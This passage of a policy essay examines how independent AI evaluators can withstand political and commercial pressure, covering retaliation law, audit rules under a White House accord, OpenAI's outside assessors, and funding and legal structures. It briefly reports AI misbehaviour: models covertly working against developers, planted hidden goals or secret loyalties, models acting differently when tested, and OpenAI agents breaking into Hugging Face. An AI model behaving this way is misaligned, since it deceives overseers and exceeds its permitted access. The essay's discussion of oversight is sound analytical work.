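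Such an evaluator could also receive conflicting instructions from Congress and the president. Morrison Foerster reports that the Justice Department issued a legal opinion in the third quarter of 2026 saying that some presidential communications with private parties could be kept from Congress. If a committee demanded those messages and the White House told the evaluator to withhold them, the evaluator would need lawyers whichever instruction it followed.

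### Telling retaliation from a lawful inquiry

A group that claims retaliation has to show that officials acted because of its protected speech, and that the action was serious enough to deter an ordinary person from speaking. Motive is hard to prove from outside, but four questions help. Courts have relied on similar considerations, though the questions are not an official checklist.

**What specific evidence did officials have before they asked for information?** A donor's complaint or an unexplained payment is a reason to investigate, but a critical report is not. In a criminal case, a grand jury's finding of probable cause makes retaliation much harder to prove, which is one reason the SPLC is in a weaker position than Media Matters.

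Boasberg suspended the visa policy largely because it treated comparable groups differently. A foreigner could lose a visa for wanting platforms to moderate more, but not for wanting them to moderate less.

An inquiry is more credible if it began with career staff noticing a problem in a filing than if a politician or company the group had just criticised asked for it. Officials' threats to a group's business partners can support a lawsuit under *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, so an evaluator has reason to keep a record of any official contact with its bank, funders or AI partners.

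**Is the demand in proportion to the suspicion?** This test has the strongest support in case law. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the state was suing the civil rights group for operating there without registering, and demanded the names of all its Alabama members. A state court fined the group $100,000 for refusing. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, because members whose names had become public had lost jobs and received threats, and because the names had little to do with whether the group should have registered.

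*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) extended this protection to donors even though not all of them could show such dangers. California had required tens of thousands of charities to report their major donors so that it could investigate fraud, but it hardly ever used the lists to start an investigation. The Court struck down the rule 6–3, finding a "dramatic mismatch" between the state's purpose and the amount of information it collected. An evaluator could use the same argument against an official who was suspicious of one foreign grant but demanded the name of every donor.

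The FTC's investigation of Media Matters does badly on all four questions. The agency said it was looking for a boycott conspiracy, but Sooknanan concluded that this was a pretext. Before he became the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson publicly called on it to investigate people fighting disinformation, and he later hired staff who had criticised Media Matters. The demand covered Media Matters' finances, methods and communications with other watchdogs, far more than the agency needed to find out whether advertisers had agreed on a boycott. The injunction is only preliminary, but the evidence behind it is unusually strong because officials had said so much in public.

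The People's Forum subpoena is harder to judge. Smith had specific evidence of large payments from Singham, who reportedly works closely with the Chinese government, and he asked twice for answers before issuing the subpoena. He doesn't need proof of a violation, because his committee writes tax law and may investigate whether it works. His demand for the group's communications with Singham fits that purpose well.

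The demand for information about other donors fits an inquiry into Chinese influence less well, because someone in New York who gave The People's Forum $50 has nothing to do with that influence. Smith's letters also cite the group's opposition to the war against Iran, but that opposition is lawful whoever pays for it. The subpoena therefore looks like a legitimate inquiry with one excessive demand, made by a politician who dislikes the group's views. A judge might narrow a similar demand from a state attorney general, but The People's Forum probably cannot get a ruling on Smith's unless it refuses to comply.

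### The invented evaluator's legal bill

Few nonprofits publish what an investigation cost them. The most useful figure is Media Matters' $15 million in 20 months, or $9 million a year. That is far too high for a single inquiry because it includes the cost of several lawsuits with one of the world's richest men. The table therefore applies different fractions of the annual figure, all rough guesses, to the invented evaluator, which has 50 employees and spends $20 million a year.

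| Situation | Fraction of Media Matters' annual cost | Cost for a year | Share of budget | Equivalent jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One inquiry, settled by negotiation | One tenth | $900,000 | 4.5 percent | 2 |
| One inquiry, fought in court | One quarter | $2.25 million | 11 percent | 6 |
| Several inquiries and private lawsuits | All of it | $9 million | 45 percent | 22 |

Staff time is an additional cost. If six senior people each spent a third of their time on the case for six months, the evaluator would lose a year of one person's work, worth about $400,000 at its average cost per employee.

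The evaluator could survive a single inquiry if it could spend all its money freely. But if the foundation's $14 million and the UK government's $3 million may pay only for research, legal fees would have to come from the $3 million that individuals give, and a case that went to court would use up three quarters of it. Those individuals are also the donors most likely to stop giving if investigators ask for donors' names.

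A group that wins in court would recover only some of the money it spent, and slowly. A group that defeats a state official in a civil rights case can usually recover reasonable legal fees. One that defeats a federal agency may recover fees if the government's position was not substantially justified, but generally at a capped hourly rate well below what specialist lawyers charge. A group that complies with a congressional subpoena gets nothing back, even if the committee finds no wrongdoing.

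## Who is allowed to audit: approval and access as leverage

An evaluator can keep its tax exemption, donors and foreign staff and still have nothing to test, because an AI company can choose another evaluator. The rejected evaluator has no decision to appeal and may never learn whether an official's opinion influenced the company's choice.

American courts offer evaluators little protection. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a government generally may not terminate a contractor for criticising it. The Court limited that ruling to existing relationships, so it does not clearly protect an evaluator bidding for government work for the first time. A private company can turn an evaluator away for almost any reason, since the First Amendment binds only governments. If an official coerced the company into doing so, the evaluator could sue under *National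 Rifle Association v. Vullo*, but its main witness would be the company, which might prefer to stay on good terms with the official.

Whoever chooses the auditor can also distort the result without pressuring anyone. Suppose an AI company has weak safety controls, and ten qualified firms could audit them, but only two would pass them. With a randomly chosen auditor, the company would have a 20 percent chance of passing. If the company chooses the auditor after reading the firms' earlier reports and discussing the scope of the work with each, its chance is close to 100 percent. This can happen even if all ten firms are honest. But the eight stricter firms lose the work, and some may be more lenient next year.

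### The audit clause in the White House Accord

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Later government statements list SpaceX as the signatory in place of xAI because SpaceX owns xAI.

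Each company promised four layers of controls and audits, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The first layer is internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it hacks into other systems. The second is an internal team that checks that the controls work. The third, the audit clause, requires the company to partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The fourth is an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

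Under this clause, an auditor checks a company's controls against the company's own intentions, so a company with modest controls could pass. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

The Accord created no new legal requirements. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories did accept that Congress or regulators might eventually turn the four layers into law.

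The companies had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published dates it had agreed with them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five commitments:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to check that its models are safe |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
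| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls into effect |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to review compliance |

The companies will therefore hire auditors up to a month before the minimum standards exist. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

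The company chooses the auditor and will normally pay it too, unless it picks an evaluator that refuses company money. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the text doesn't specify who qualifies, define independence or set rules on conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that had helped design the controls, give it a narrow scope and announce a favourable report. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, explain their methods and submit to outside quality reviews. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another professional auditor argues that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

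Both writers would gain from such rules. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, and an accreditation scheme modelled on existing cybersecurity audits would suit her firm better than it would suit a research nonprofit with 50 employees. But the gap they describe is real, and a company that wanted an undemanding audit could exploit it.

The Accord also does not require anyone to publish the audit's findings. The auditor reports to a board committee, so the public might learn only that an audit took place. An evaluator that wants to publish has to negotiate that right with each company.

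Officials have no formal part in choosing auditors yet. Trump told reporters that the White House was considering a ten-person AI safety committee, according to Deutscher's *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026). If that committee started recommending auditors, companies that need government contracts and export licences would probably follow its recommendations. The administration has already chosen to keep similar rules private. In August 2026 the leading companies agreed to let the government review frontier models under a new framework. Officials did not plan to release the framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), so outsiders cannot check which models it covers or what thresholds the government applies.

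### OpenAI's four assessors

By early December, only OpenAI among the six companies was known to have named assessors as part of its Accord commitments. It signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Mowshowitz quotes the terms of three of the agreements.

Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI agreed to provide selected unreleased models, checkpoints (versions saved partway through training), relevant training data, records from its monitoring systems, and conversations with researchers. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

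The conversations are restricted more tightly, because Apollo may not publish anything it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a team had skipped a safety test, and Apollo couldn't establish this independently, OpenAI could keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then tell readers only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

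METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It can sample checkpoints from that run and read the logs and monitoring records. Within those limits it chooses what to investigate.

Goodfire's work is the hardest to call independent. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training and will write mainly for OpenAI's staff, though Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the deal down. An assessor still has a reason to be gentle with a company that might make another offer.

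In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to embed evaluators and give them the same access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. The November agreements provide "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms do not meet Altman's pledge.

OpenAI's choices of METR and Apollo suggest that companies don't always look for the most lenient auditor. METR had investigated OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Apollo specialises in catching models that deceive. But a company that picks demanding assessors can still control what they find by controlling what they see. Within three weeks, Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's project, which OpenAI disputes.

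The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. The teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only ask the model questions failed. Most outside auditors have similarly limited access.

The other five signatories have until the end of December to hire an auditor. Anthropic, Google and Meta worked with METR in its pilot assessment of AI agents, but none of them has to work with it again.

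### The attacks on effective altruism and METR

Effective altruism is a movement that urges people to use evidence to work out how their time and money can do the most good. Its early causes included malaria prevention, and many of its followers now work on preventing disasters caused by AI. The Trump administration started attacking the movement by name in mid-September 2026, after several AI company leaders called for slower development.

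The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Emil Michael, an under secretary in the department, called the ideology behind the AI safety movement "pretty dystopian", and David Sacks, a Trump adviser, described groups linked to effective altruism as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", according to Forlini (2026) in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*.

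No official action against an evaluator followed from these statements. But Michael is a vice chair of the government task force that negotiated the December audit deadlines, as is Andrew Ferguson, who led the FTC when it investigated Media Matters. Nothing suggests that either man has tried to block an auditor. A company's lobbyists could still decide, without hearing from either man, that an evaluator with no links to effective altruism would be safer.

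The criticism then extended to METR. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

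Some older facts, added to these, strengthen the case against METR. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and METR grew out of a research centre that Christiano founded. Coefficient Giving, which has funded Apollo and Redwood, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. People in this small field work together, marry each other and may hope to be hired by each other. They also share beliefs about AI that most of the public has never examined. Even an evaluator who takes no money from a company can still find it painful to publish something that would damage a friend who works there.

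METR has answered that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies, which is true but does not address personal ties. It also says that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. That is more relevant, though critics could reasonably ask when OpenAI and Christiano began discussing the appointment.

The two complaints also imply different errors. Evaluators who are too friendly with AI companies would tend to understate the dangers of those companies' models, while evaluators who belong to a movement that expects disaster would tend to overstate them. An evaluator could make both mistakes on different questions, but a critic who raises both complaints should say which published results are wrong and whether they understate or overstate the danger. Neither Curi nor Scribner reports that any official did so.

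AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to judging models. This is a good argument for letting evaluators hire former employees of those companies, because few other people have seen how a frontier model is built. But it doesn't justify letting someone assess a company where their spouse holds a senior position. If five of an evaluator's 50 employees had such ties to one company, the evaluator could assign that company's assessment to the other 45, but an evaluator with four employees might have to turn the work down.

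### Accounting firms and defence contractors

If officials distrust METR, they could turn to established firms, but those firms have conflicts of interest too. A company listed on an American stock exchange chooses and pays its own financial auditor. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than auditing. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect auditors.

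American accounting rules also cover personal ties, and applying them to METR gives a more exact judgement than its critics have offered. An accounting firm is not independent if the spouse of someone on the audit team sits on the client's board during the audit. Christiano's appointment would have broken a similar rule if it had overlapped with the investigation, but METR says it did not. A person who moves from a client to its auditor may not work on the audit of any period when the client employed them. Under a similar rule, METR could hire the former Anthropic employee but would have to keep them off assessments of Anthropic that covered their time there.

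METR refuses money from companies, a stricter rule than any that accountants accept, but no outside body checks whether METR follows its own rules. The large accounting firms have such a body for their financial audits, but they also do business with AI companies. PwC, for instance, became a reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024.

Booz Allen, a large defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations focus on performance and omit important questions, such as how often a model writes code with security flaws. This technical criticism is fair, but Booz Allen gets nearly all its revenue from the US government. In January 2026 the Treasury Department cancelled all its contracts with the firm because one of its workers had leaked tax records, including Trump's, years earlier. The Treasury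 had a serious reason, but the cancellation shows how quickly the government can hurt such a firm. An administration that had praised an unsafe model would have less to fear from Booz Allen than from METR.

An objection to close ties with the audited company applies to every likely auditor, so a consistent official would want the same disclosure and recusal rules for all of them. If officials rejected METR citing one marriage but approved a firm that sells the audited company's products, the ties would probably not be their real reason.

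Some proposals that circulated in September would make matters worse. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models, which would give every reviewer a commercial reason to find fault. A former Trump adviser wanted the programmer John Carmack to step in. One White House official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise and need to agree among themselves on what they want. That approach would let the companies decide who is fit to audit them.

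### The government's own testers

The US government has its own testing centre, CAISSI, in the Commerce Department. On 8 November 2026, PBS News carried an Associated Press report, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, that a White House office had recently asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally. The Associated Press cited unnamed sources and said the arrangement raised concerns about the centre's independence.

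CAISSI is part of the executive branch, so the president's staff may ordinarily ask what it is doing. A White House that is negotiating safety commitments with AI companies also has good reason to want test results quickly. The informality is a problem because a remark in a weekly call leaves no record, whereas a formal order to change or delay a result would leave one that Congress or an inspector general could demand. The published account does not show that anyone changed a result.

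CAISSI's position also affects outside evaluators. If companies can point to a favourable government test, they have less need for a second opinion from METR or Apollo. An evaluator that contradicts CAISSI would also be contradicting the White House.

A model has a secret loyalty if hidden training makes it advance a particular person's or group's interests whenever it can. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argues that Commerce, the National Security Agency and the military all have good reason to look for models secretly loyal to an AI company or to China, but that no one in the executive branch has a similar reason to look for models loyal to the executive branch itself. Yet every government institution now able to evaluate frontier models sits in that branch and does this work in secret.

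AI companies also need the goodwill of the executive branch. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four of these companies. The Commerce Department decides on chip export licences, and other departments enforce competition law and approve software for government use. Companies that depend on a regulator learn to guess what it wants, so an official would not have to ask one to bias its model. Access for testing could make the guessing easier, since an agency that inspects a model closely can also let the developer know which answers the agency prefers.

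The claim that the executive has no motive is a little too strong. A new president would be glad to discover that a predecessor had tampered with the government's AI systems, and career staff or a rival agency might want to expose it sooner. But the sitting president can stop most of them from looking, or from publishing what they find. The argument also applies to presidents of either party. The Foundation's example of pressure on private companies is the Biden White House's push for social media platforms to remove posts about the pandemic.

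The Foundation wants Congress to set up an evaluator in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, or in a similar new body. The president appoints the GAO's head to a 15-year term from names that congressional leaders recommend, and only Congress can remove that person. Such an evaluator would be better protected from the White House than CAISI, which sits in the Commerce Department. It would still be exposed to pressure from Congress, where House Republicans proposed in 2025 to cut the GAO's budget by about half.

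Independent evaluators could start this work without a new law. Congressional offices mostly use the same commercial products as everyone else, so a nonprofit that tests those products is also testing what legislators use. The Foundation suggests that AI companies might welcome the tests. A company that regularly lets outsiders search its models for hidden loyalties can truthfully tell an official who wants one added that someone would find it.

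### The European and Californian rules

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most powerful general-purpose models, but not to use an outside evaluator. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, does call for outside evaluators. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

A company that signed the code chooses its own evaluator, but it must pick one with real expertise in the relevant risk, adequate information security and a commitment to protect trade secrets. It can go without an outside evaluator if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It then has to explain why to the EU's AI Office. The second exception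 could become a loophole if companies offered terms that no serious evaluator would accept.

Unlike the Accord, the code also requires signatories to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to study a model once it is on the market, and forbids legal or technical retaliation against those who publish their findings. This protection applies as long as evaluators respect certain limits, such as not misusing private data. If a signatory closed an evaluator's account after a critical report, the evaluator could complain to the AI Office.

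California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies on disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and describe in it how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but it can lawfully report that they weren't involved at all.

| | White House Accord | EU code of practice | California SB 53 |
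|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary, but a route to compliance with the AI Act | Law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| Must the company use an outsider? | Yes | Yes, with two exceptions | No |
| Who chooses? | The company | The company | The company |
| Required qualifications | "Independent", with no definition | Expertise, security and confidentiality | None |
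| Who gets the findings? | A committee of the board | The EU's AI Office | The public gets a summary |

*AI Audits*, a memo that compares the European code with several American state measures, describes stricter bills in Illinois and Michigan, with requirements on auditors' independence, access and publication. These bills address most of what the Accord leaves out.

Under all three sets of rules in the table, the company still chooses its auditor. Europe limits that choice most, because a regulator can question a poor one, but this also gives the regulator some power over evaluators. The AI Office could decide that an evaluator is not qualified, and the European Commission can appoint its own experts. If a government assigned auditors directly, companies could no longer shop for lenient ones, but the government could exclude its critics. Drawing each auditor by lot from a list of qualified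 firms would reduce both problems, though someone would still have to decide which firms go on the list.

Better rules for selecting evaluators would not guarantee reliable results. Apollo Research (2026) warns that frontier models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use and adapt their behaviour, which could undermine the assessments that European and Californian law provide for. An evaluator with access to a model's internal reasoning and training records is more likely to notice this than one that sees only the model's answers.

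### Argentina's inflation economists

A government that cannot choose who measures something may penalize those who do, as Argentina's did over inflation. In 2007 the government took control of the official consumer price index and removed the statistician in charge of it. By 2011 the official inflation rate was around 10 percent, while private economists put it at more than 20 percent. The commerce secretary, Guillermo Moreno, demanded to see the economists' methods, declared them unsound and fined several consultancies 500,000 pesos each (about $125,000) under a law against misleading advertising.

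The fines frightened some economists into silence, but opposition members of Congress, who had parliamentary immunity, began publishing a monthly average of the private estimates. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over its official data in 2013, and Argentine courts later annulled fines.

Moreno used an ordinary consumer protection law to attack the economists' methods instead of producing better data. American officials could similarly accuse an AI evaluator of misleading the public with an unsound test. The evaluator could not easily prove that its method was sound, because there is no agreed standard for testing frontier AI.

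The comparison fails on access because Argentine economists collected prices in shops, where anyone could read them. The government could not stop the research by withholding permission. It had to punish people, who could then challenge the punishment in court. An evaluator needs the company's invitation to study an unreleased model. If the company does not renew it, the evaluator has no fine to challenge, and legislators cannot publish the result because nobody has measured it.

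An evaluator can buy an account and test a released model without anyone's approval, although the company can close the account. But an account doesn't let it study training records or models that companies use only internally. An evaluator that lost its special access at every company could still report what the public version of a model does, but it could not test a more capable version that the company's engineers were already using.

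## Building an evaluator that can withstand pressure

The founder of an evaluator can't force an AI company to grant access, and can't stop a government from opening an inquiry. But the founder and first funders choose the legal form, country, mix of income and contract terms, which largely determine how long the evaluator could keep working under pressure. Every protection has a drawback, and several guard against one kind of pressure by exposing the evaluator to another.

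### Legal form

A public charity is usually the right form for an evaluator that depends on grants, because donors prefer charities and no AI company can buy one. But the IRS may take time to recognise a new charity. Luthien, a small AI safety organisation, was still waiting for recognition in early 2026 when it announced that it would become a public benefit corporation instead. It also complained that grants arrived too slowly, and it had joined a start-up programme that required a for-profit structure.

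A 501(c)(4) organisation has less to lose from revocation because its donors cannot deduct their gifts anyway. But an evaluator that chose this form for safety would immediately incur most of the loss it was trying to avoid. For the invented evaluator, that would be at least $1.25 million a year in lost gifts and extra paperwork. That cost is reasonable for a group that wants to lobby without limit, but not for one that mainly tests models.

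A public benefit corporation has no tax exemption to lose and can raise money from investors. But a charity that wants to convert can't simply give its assets to a company owned by investors. Apollo Research had an outside firm value the intellectual property it wanted to take with it, then bought it from the nonprofit at that price.

The FTC can also act against a for-profit evaluator for deceptive business practices, a power that does not cover most charities. Officials who wanted to call a safety test misleading could therefore pursue a company more easily than a charity.

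Dependence on customers is probably the larger drawback. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that evaluators who need continuing business from AI companies have an incentive to produce favourable assessments. Officials can also exploit this dependence, because an AI company that wants federal contracts may drop an unpopular evaluator more readily than a committed foundation would.

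A unit inside a university can use the university's lawyers, reputation and tax exemption, but the university decides whether to fight the government. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze about $2.2 billion of Harvard's research grants after the university rejected its demands over governance, hiring and admissions. Harvard sued a week later. On 3 September Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the freeze was unlawful and had violated the First Amendment, and payments began to resume. The government appealed in December.

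Harvard kept control of its hiring and admissions, but it lost months of research and ended the 2025 financial year with a $113 million deficit. While the grants case continued, Harvard also had to fight the government's attempt to stop it from enrolling foreign students. A judge blocked that attempt.

Few organisations could have waited as long as Harvard. Federal research money made up only about 11 percent of its revenue, and its endowment exceeded $50 billion, although donors had restricted most of that to particular purposes. Columbia University, under similar pressure, agreed in July 2025 to pay the government more than $200 million and accept an outside monitor. An evaluation group at Columbia would have had to accept that agreement even if it disapproved.

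An organisation that wants both to test models and to campaign can put these activities in separate bodies, or leave the campaigning to others. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) describes AVERI, a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded to advocate for outside audits of AI companies. Evaluators have less need to campaign for audits themselves if a group like AVERI is doing so.

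If the hypothetical evaluator set up its own advocacy group, two extra employees at its average cost of $400,000 each would add $800,000 a year, or 4 percent of its budget. The evaluator could then avoid lobbying, which would make it easier to rely on the scientific exemption in the foreign-agent law. The separation would help less in an investigation. If the two organizations shared an email system, one demand for documents could expose both. Critics of the advocacy group would probably mention the evaluator anyway.

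### Moving to another country

Central European University (CEU), which George Soros founded in 1991, was teaching American-accredited degrees in Budapest when a 2017 law required foreign universities to have a campus in their home country. CEU tried to comply, but the Hungarian government refused to accept the agreement that would have let it keep enrolling students. After 20 months of uncertainty, CEU announced that it would move those degrees, about 80 percent of its courses, to Vienna (Science|Business).

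Central European University (CEU) moved from Budapest to Vienna in stages. According to Times Higher Education's *A sad goodbye to CEU's soul city*, new students spent 2019–20 on both campuses, while continuing students finished their degrees in Budapest. TRT World's *Students at Soros-funded university endure nightmare Vienna move* (2021) reported that the move was a long bureaucratic ordeal for some students from outside Europe.

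CEU kept its degrees but no longer teaches them in Hungary. With more than 1,400 students, it remained about as large as it had planned to be in Vienna. The EU's highest court ruled against the Hungarian law in 2020, too late to change the university's situation, according to Német (2026), in *A CEU nyitott a budapesti visszatérésre, de nem költözne vissza teljesen Bécsből*. CEU now has 476 employees in Vienna and 312 in Budapest, where most do administrative work.

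CEU remained partly exposed to Hungarian officials because it kept an office in Budapest. In 2024 it asked them to recognise the Budapest unit as a research site, so that it could bring in researchers from outside Europe on longer visas. According to Népszava's *Mégis visszatérhet Budapestre a CEU* (2026), they agreed on 28 April 2026, about two weeks after Prime Minister Viktor Orbán lost an election.

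CEU stayed abroad after Orbán's election defeat. Its rector, Carsten Schneider, said "You cannot move a university twice" and added that Orbán might return to power (*University exiled by Orbán to remain abroad after election defeat*, Times Higher Education, 2026). By early December CEU was asking staff and students how to develop its work in both cities, but it had not decided whether to restart teaching in Budapest (Molnár, *Visszatérésre készülhet a CEU, már zajlanak a belső egyeztetések*, 2026).

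Soros's Open Society Foundations had an easier move. It decided in May 2018 to leave Budapest for Berlin (Fortune, 2018) and completed the move that year. A grantmaker needs offices and bank accounts but no students or accreditation, so Open Society could keep funding Hungarian groups from Germany. It did lose its Budapest base, where it had run much of its international work. The move also didn't protect it from the US government, because its headquarters are in New York, and the Trump administration later targeted it.

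Russian organisations that re-formed abroad kept more of their people and reputation than their assets at home. Memorial, which researched Soviet repression, continued through new associations in Germany and Switzerland after a Russian court ordered its liquidation. Another court ordered the seizure of its Moscow offices in October 2022, on the day Memorial shared the Nobel Peace Prize. The Carnegie Moscow Center, a policy institute that the Justice Ministry closed in April 2022, reopened in Berlin a year later. Its researchers could publish freely again, but they had lost their base in Russia.

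A government can still hurt an organisation that has moved abroad. Meduza, a Russian news outlet, has been based in Latvia since 2014. When Russia declared it a foreign agent in 2021, most of its advertisers withdrew. Tens of thousands of readers began donating, but after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, payment restrictions cut off its donors inside Russia.

If an American evaluator moved to London, American officials would find it harder to reach its staff and bank accounts, but most of the leading AI companies and many of its donors would still be in the United States. A company in San Francisco that wanted to please the White House could refuse access to a British evaluator as easily as to an American one.

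Two organisations in different countries, set up before trouble starts, would offer better protection than moving one organisation abroad in an emergency. Each would need its own board, donors and staff, but both could use the same testing methods. If one had to stop, the other could at least continue testing released models. Five employees in London would cost the invented evaluator about $2 million a year, or 10 percent of its budget. The London organisation should not direct the American one's policy work, since that could make the American one a foreign agent.

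### What American states can protect

An evaluator that stays in the United States can still choose its state. Benesch's *Policing Ideology Through the Tax Code* (2026) describes a California law, section 7230 of the Government Code, that opens state grants and contracts to nonprofits with either a federal or a state tax exemption. So a nonprofit with a California exemption doesn't automatically lose its eligibility if the IRS revokes its federal exemption. An evaluator should ask a lawyer whether its state exemption would survive that revocation, especially if it obtained the state exemption by showing California its federal exemption letter.

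The law would do little for the hypothetical evaluator, which receives no state money. California can't restore the federal deduction for donors, reopen a federal grant, or excuse a foundation from federal rules on funding a non-charity. It also can't block an IRS examination or a congressional subpoena.

Eleven state attorneys general, including those of California and Maine, issued a joint statement in October 2025 condemning federal threats to nonprofits' free speech. The statement has no legal force, but it suggests which states might support a targeted charity in court. Benesch found that Republican-controlled states had generally declined to adopt comparable protections. A supportive attorney general can also lose an election, and the successor would have the same power to investigate local charities.

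Older laws in most states may be more useful. They let defendants ask a court to quickly dismiss weak lawsuits over public speech, and many make the losing plaintiff pay the defendant's legal fees. Private lawsuits accounted for most of Media Matters' legal costs, so this protection could save an evaluator more money than a statement of support would. But federal courts disagree about whether these laws apply in federal cases, and the appeals court that covers Texas has refused to apply Texas's law.

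### Sources of money

METR's list of supporters suggests that an evaluator can attract a wide range of funders without taking money from AI companies. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to an August 2026 entry in its *Updates*. It has also stopped accepting gifts from AI company employees. Barnes had previously described a policy of accepting such gifts, except from senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of METR's funding.

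Few evaluators are as well known as METR, so most will find it harder to diversify their funding. Suppose the invented evaluator replaced its $14 million foundation with four that each gave $3.5 million. Losing one would then cost it 17.5 percent of its income instead of 70 percent. Its public charity status would also be more secure, because the 2 percent cap would let it count $400,000 from each foundation as public support. That support would rise from $6.4 million to $7.6 million, or 38 percent of income, which is above the required third if the UK contract counts. Having four foundations helps less if they all get the same legal advice and share the same fear of Washington, since they could leave together.

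Small donations are vulnerable too. METR recommends giving through every.org, a platform that passes the money on in batches (METR). This saves a small finance team a lot of work, but if the platform closed the evaluator's account, it would interrupt many gifts at once. The evaluator should have a second way for those donors to give.

Government funding makes an evaluator less dependent on donors, but officials can withdraw it. With its UK contract, the invented evaluator gets 70 percent of its income from its foundation instead of 82 percent. The contract is worth having because the evaluator could survive losing it. If the contract supplied half the budget, British ministers would have considerable influence over the evaluator, even if they never tried to use that influence.

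Thurnherr and colleagues argue that government evaluators can be more independent of AI companies and can use classified information, but that building them takes a lot of public money and does little to develop outside evaluators. Grants to outsiders allow more experimentation but less quality control. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend more government involvement where both AI companies and outside evaluators have poor incentives to prevent a serious risk. That makes sense for risks such as engineered pathogens, but it does not protect against a government that wants a particular answer.

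### Staying out of policy

Epoch AI's *Support us* says that Epoch takes no position on AI policy and does not lobby, although its employees have their own opinions. It also lists paid work for xAI, Anthropic and the UK government. Epoch's neutrality makes it harder to accuse Epoch of lobbying for those clients, and keeps Epoch outside most of the rules on lobbying and foreign agents.

METR accepts more exposure. It has policy staff and comments on proposed rules. Its president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the Senate in September 2026 about the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. If METR had declined to testify, it would have been less visible to officials, but senators would have had to rely more on OpenAI's account or on people who had not investigated the attack.

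Staying silent on policy does not necessarily protect an evaluator. The Levada Center ran polls and did not campaign, but Russia widened its definition of political activity to include polling. A sensible compromise is for an evaluator to publish its results and explain them to anyone who asks, including legislators, but leave endorsing particular bills to advocacy groups. When politicians misuse its findings, it should correct them publicly, even if that annoys an ally.

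### Reserves

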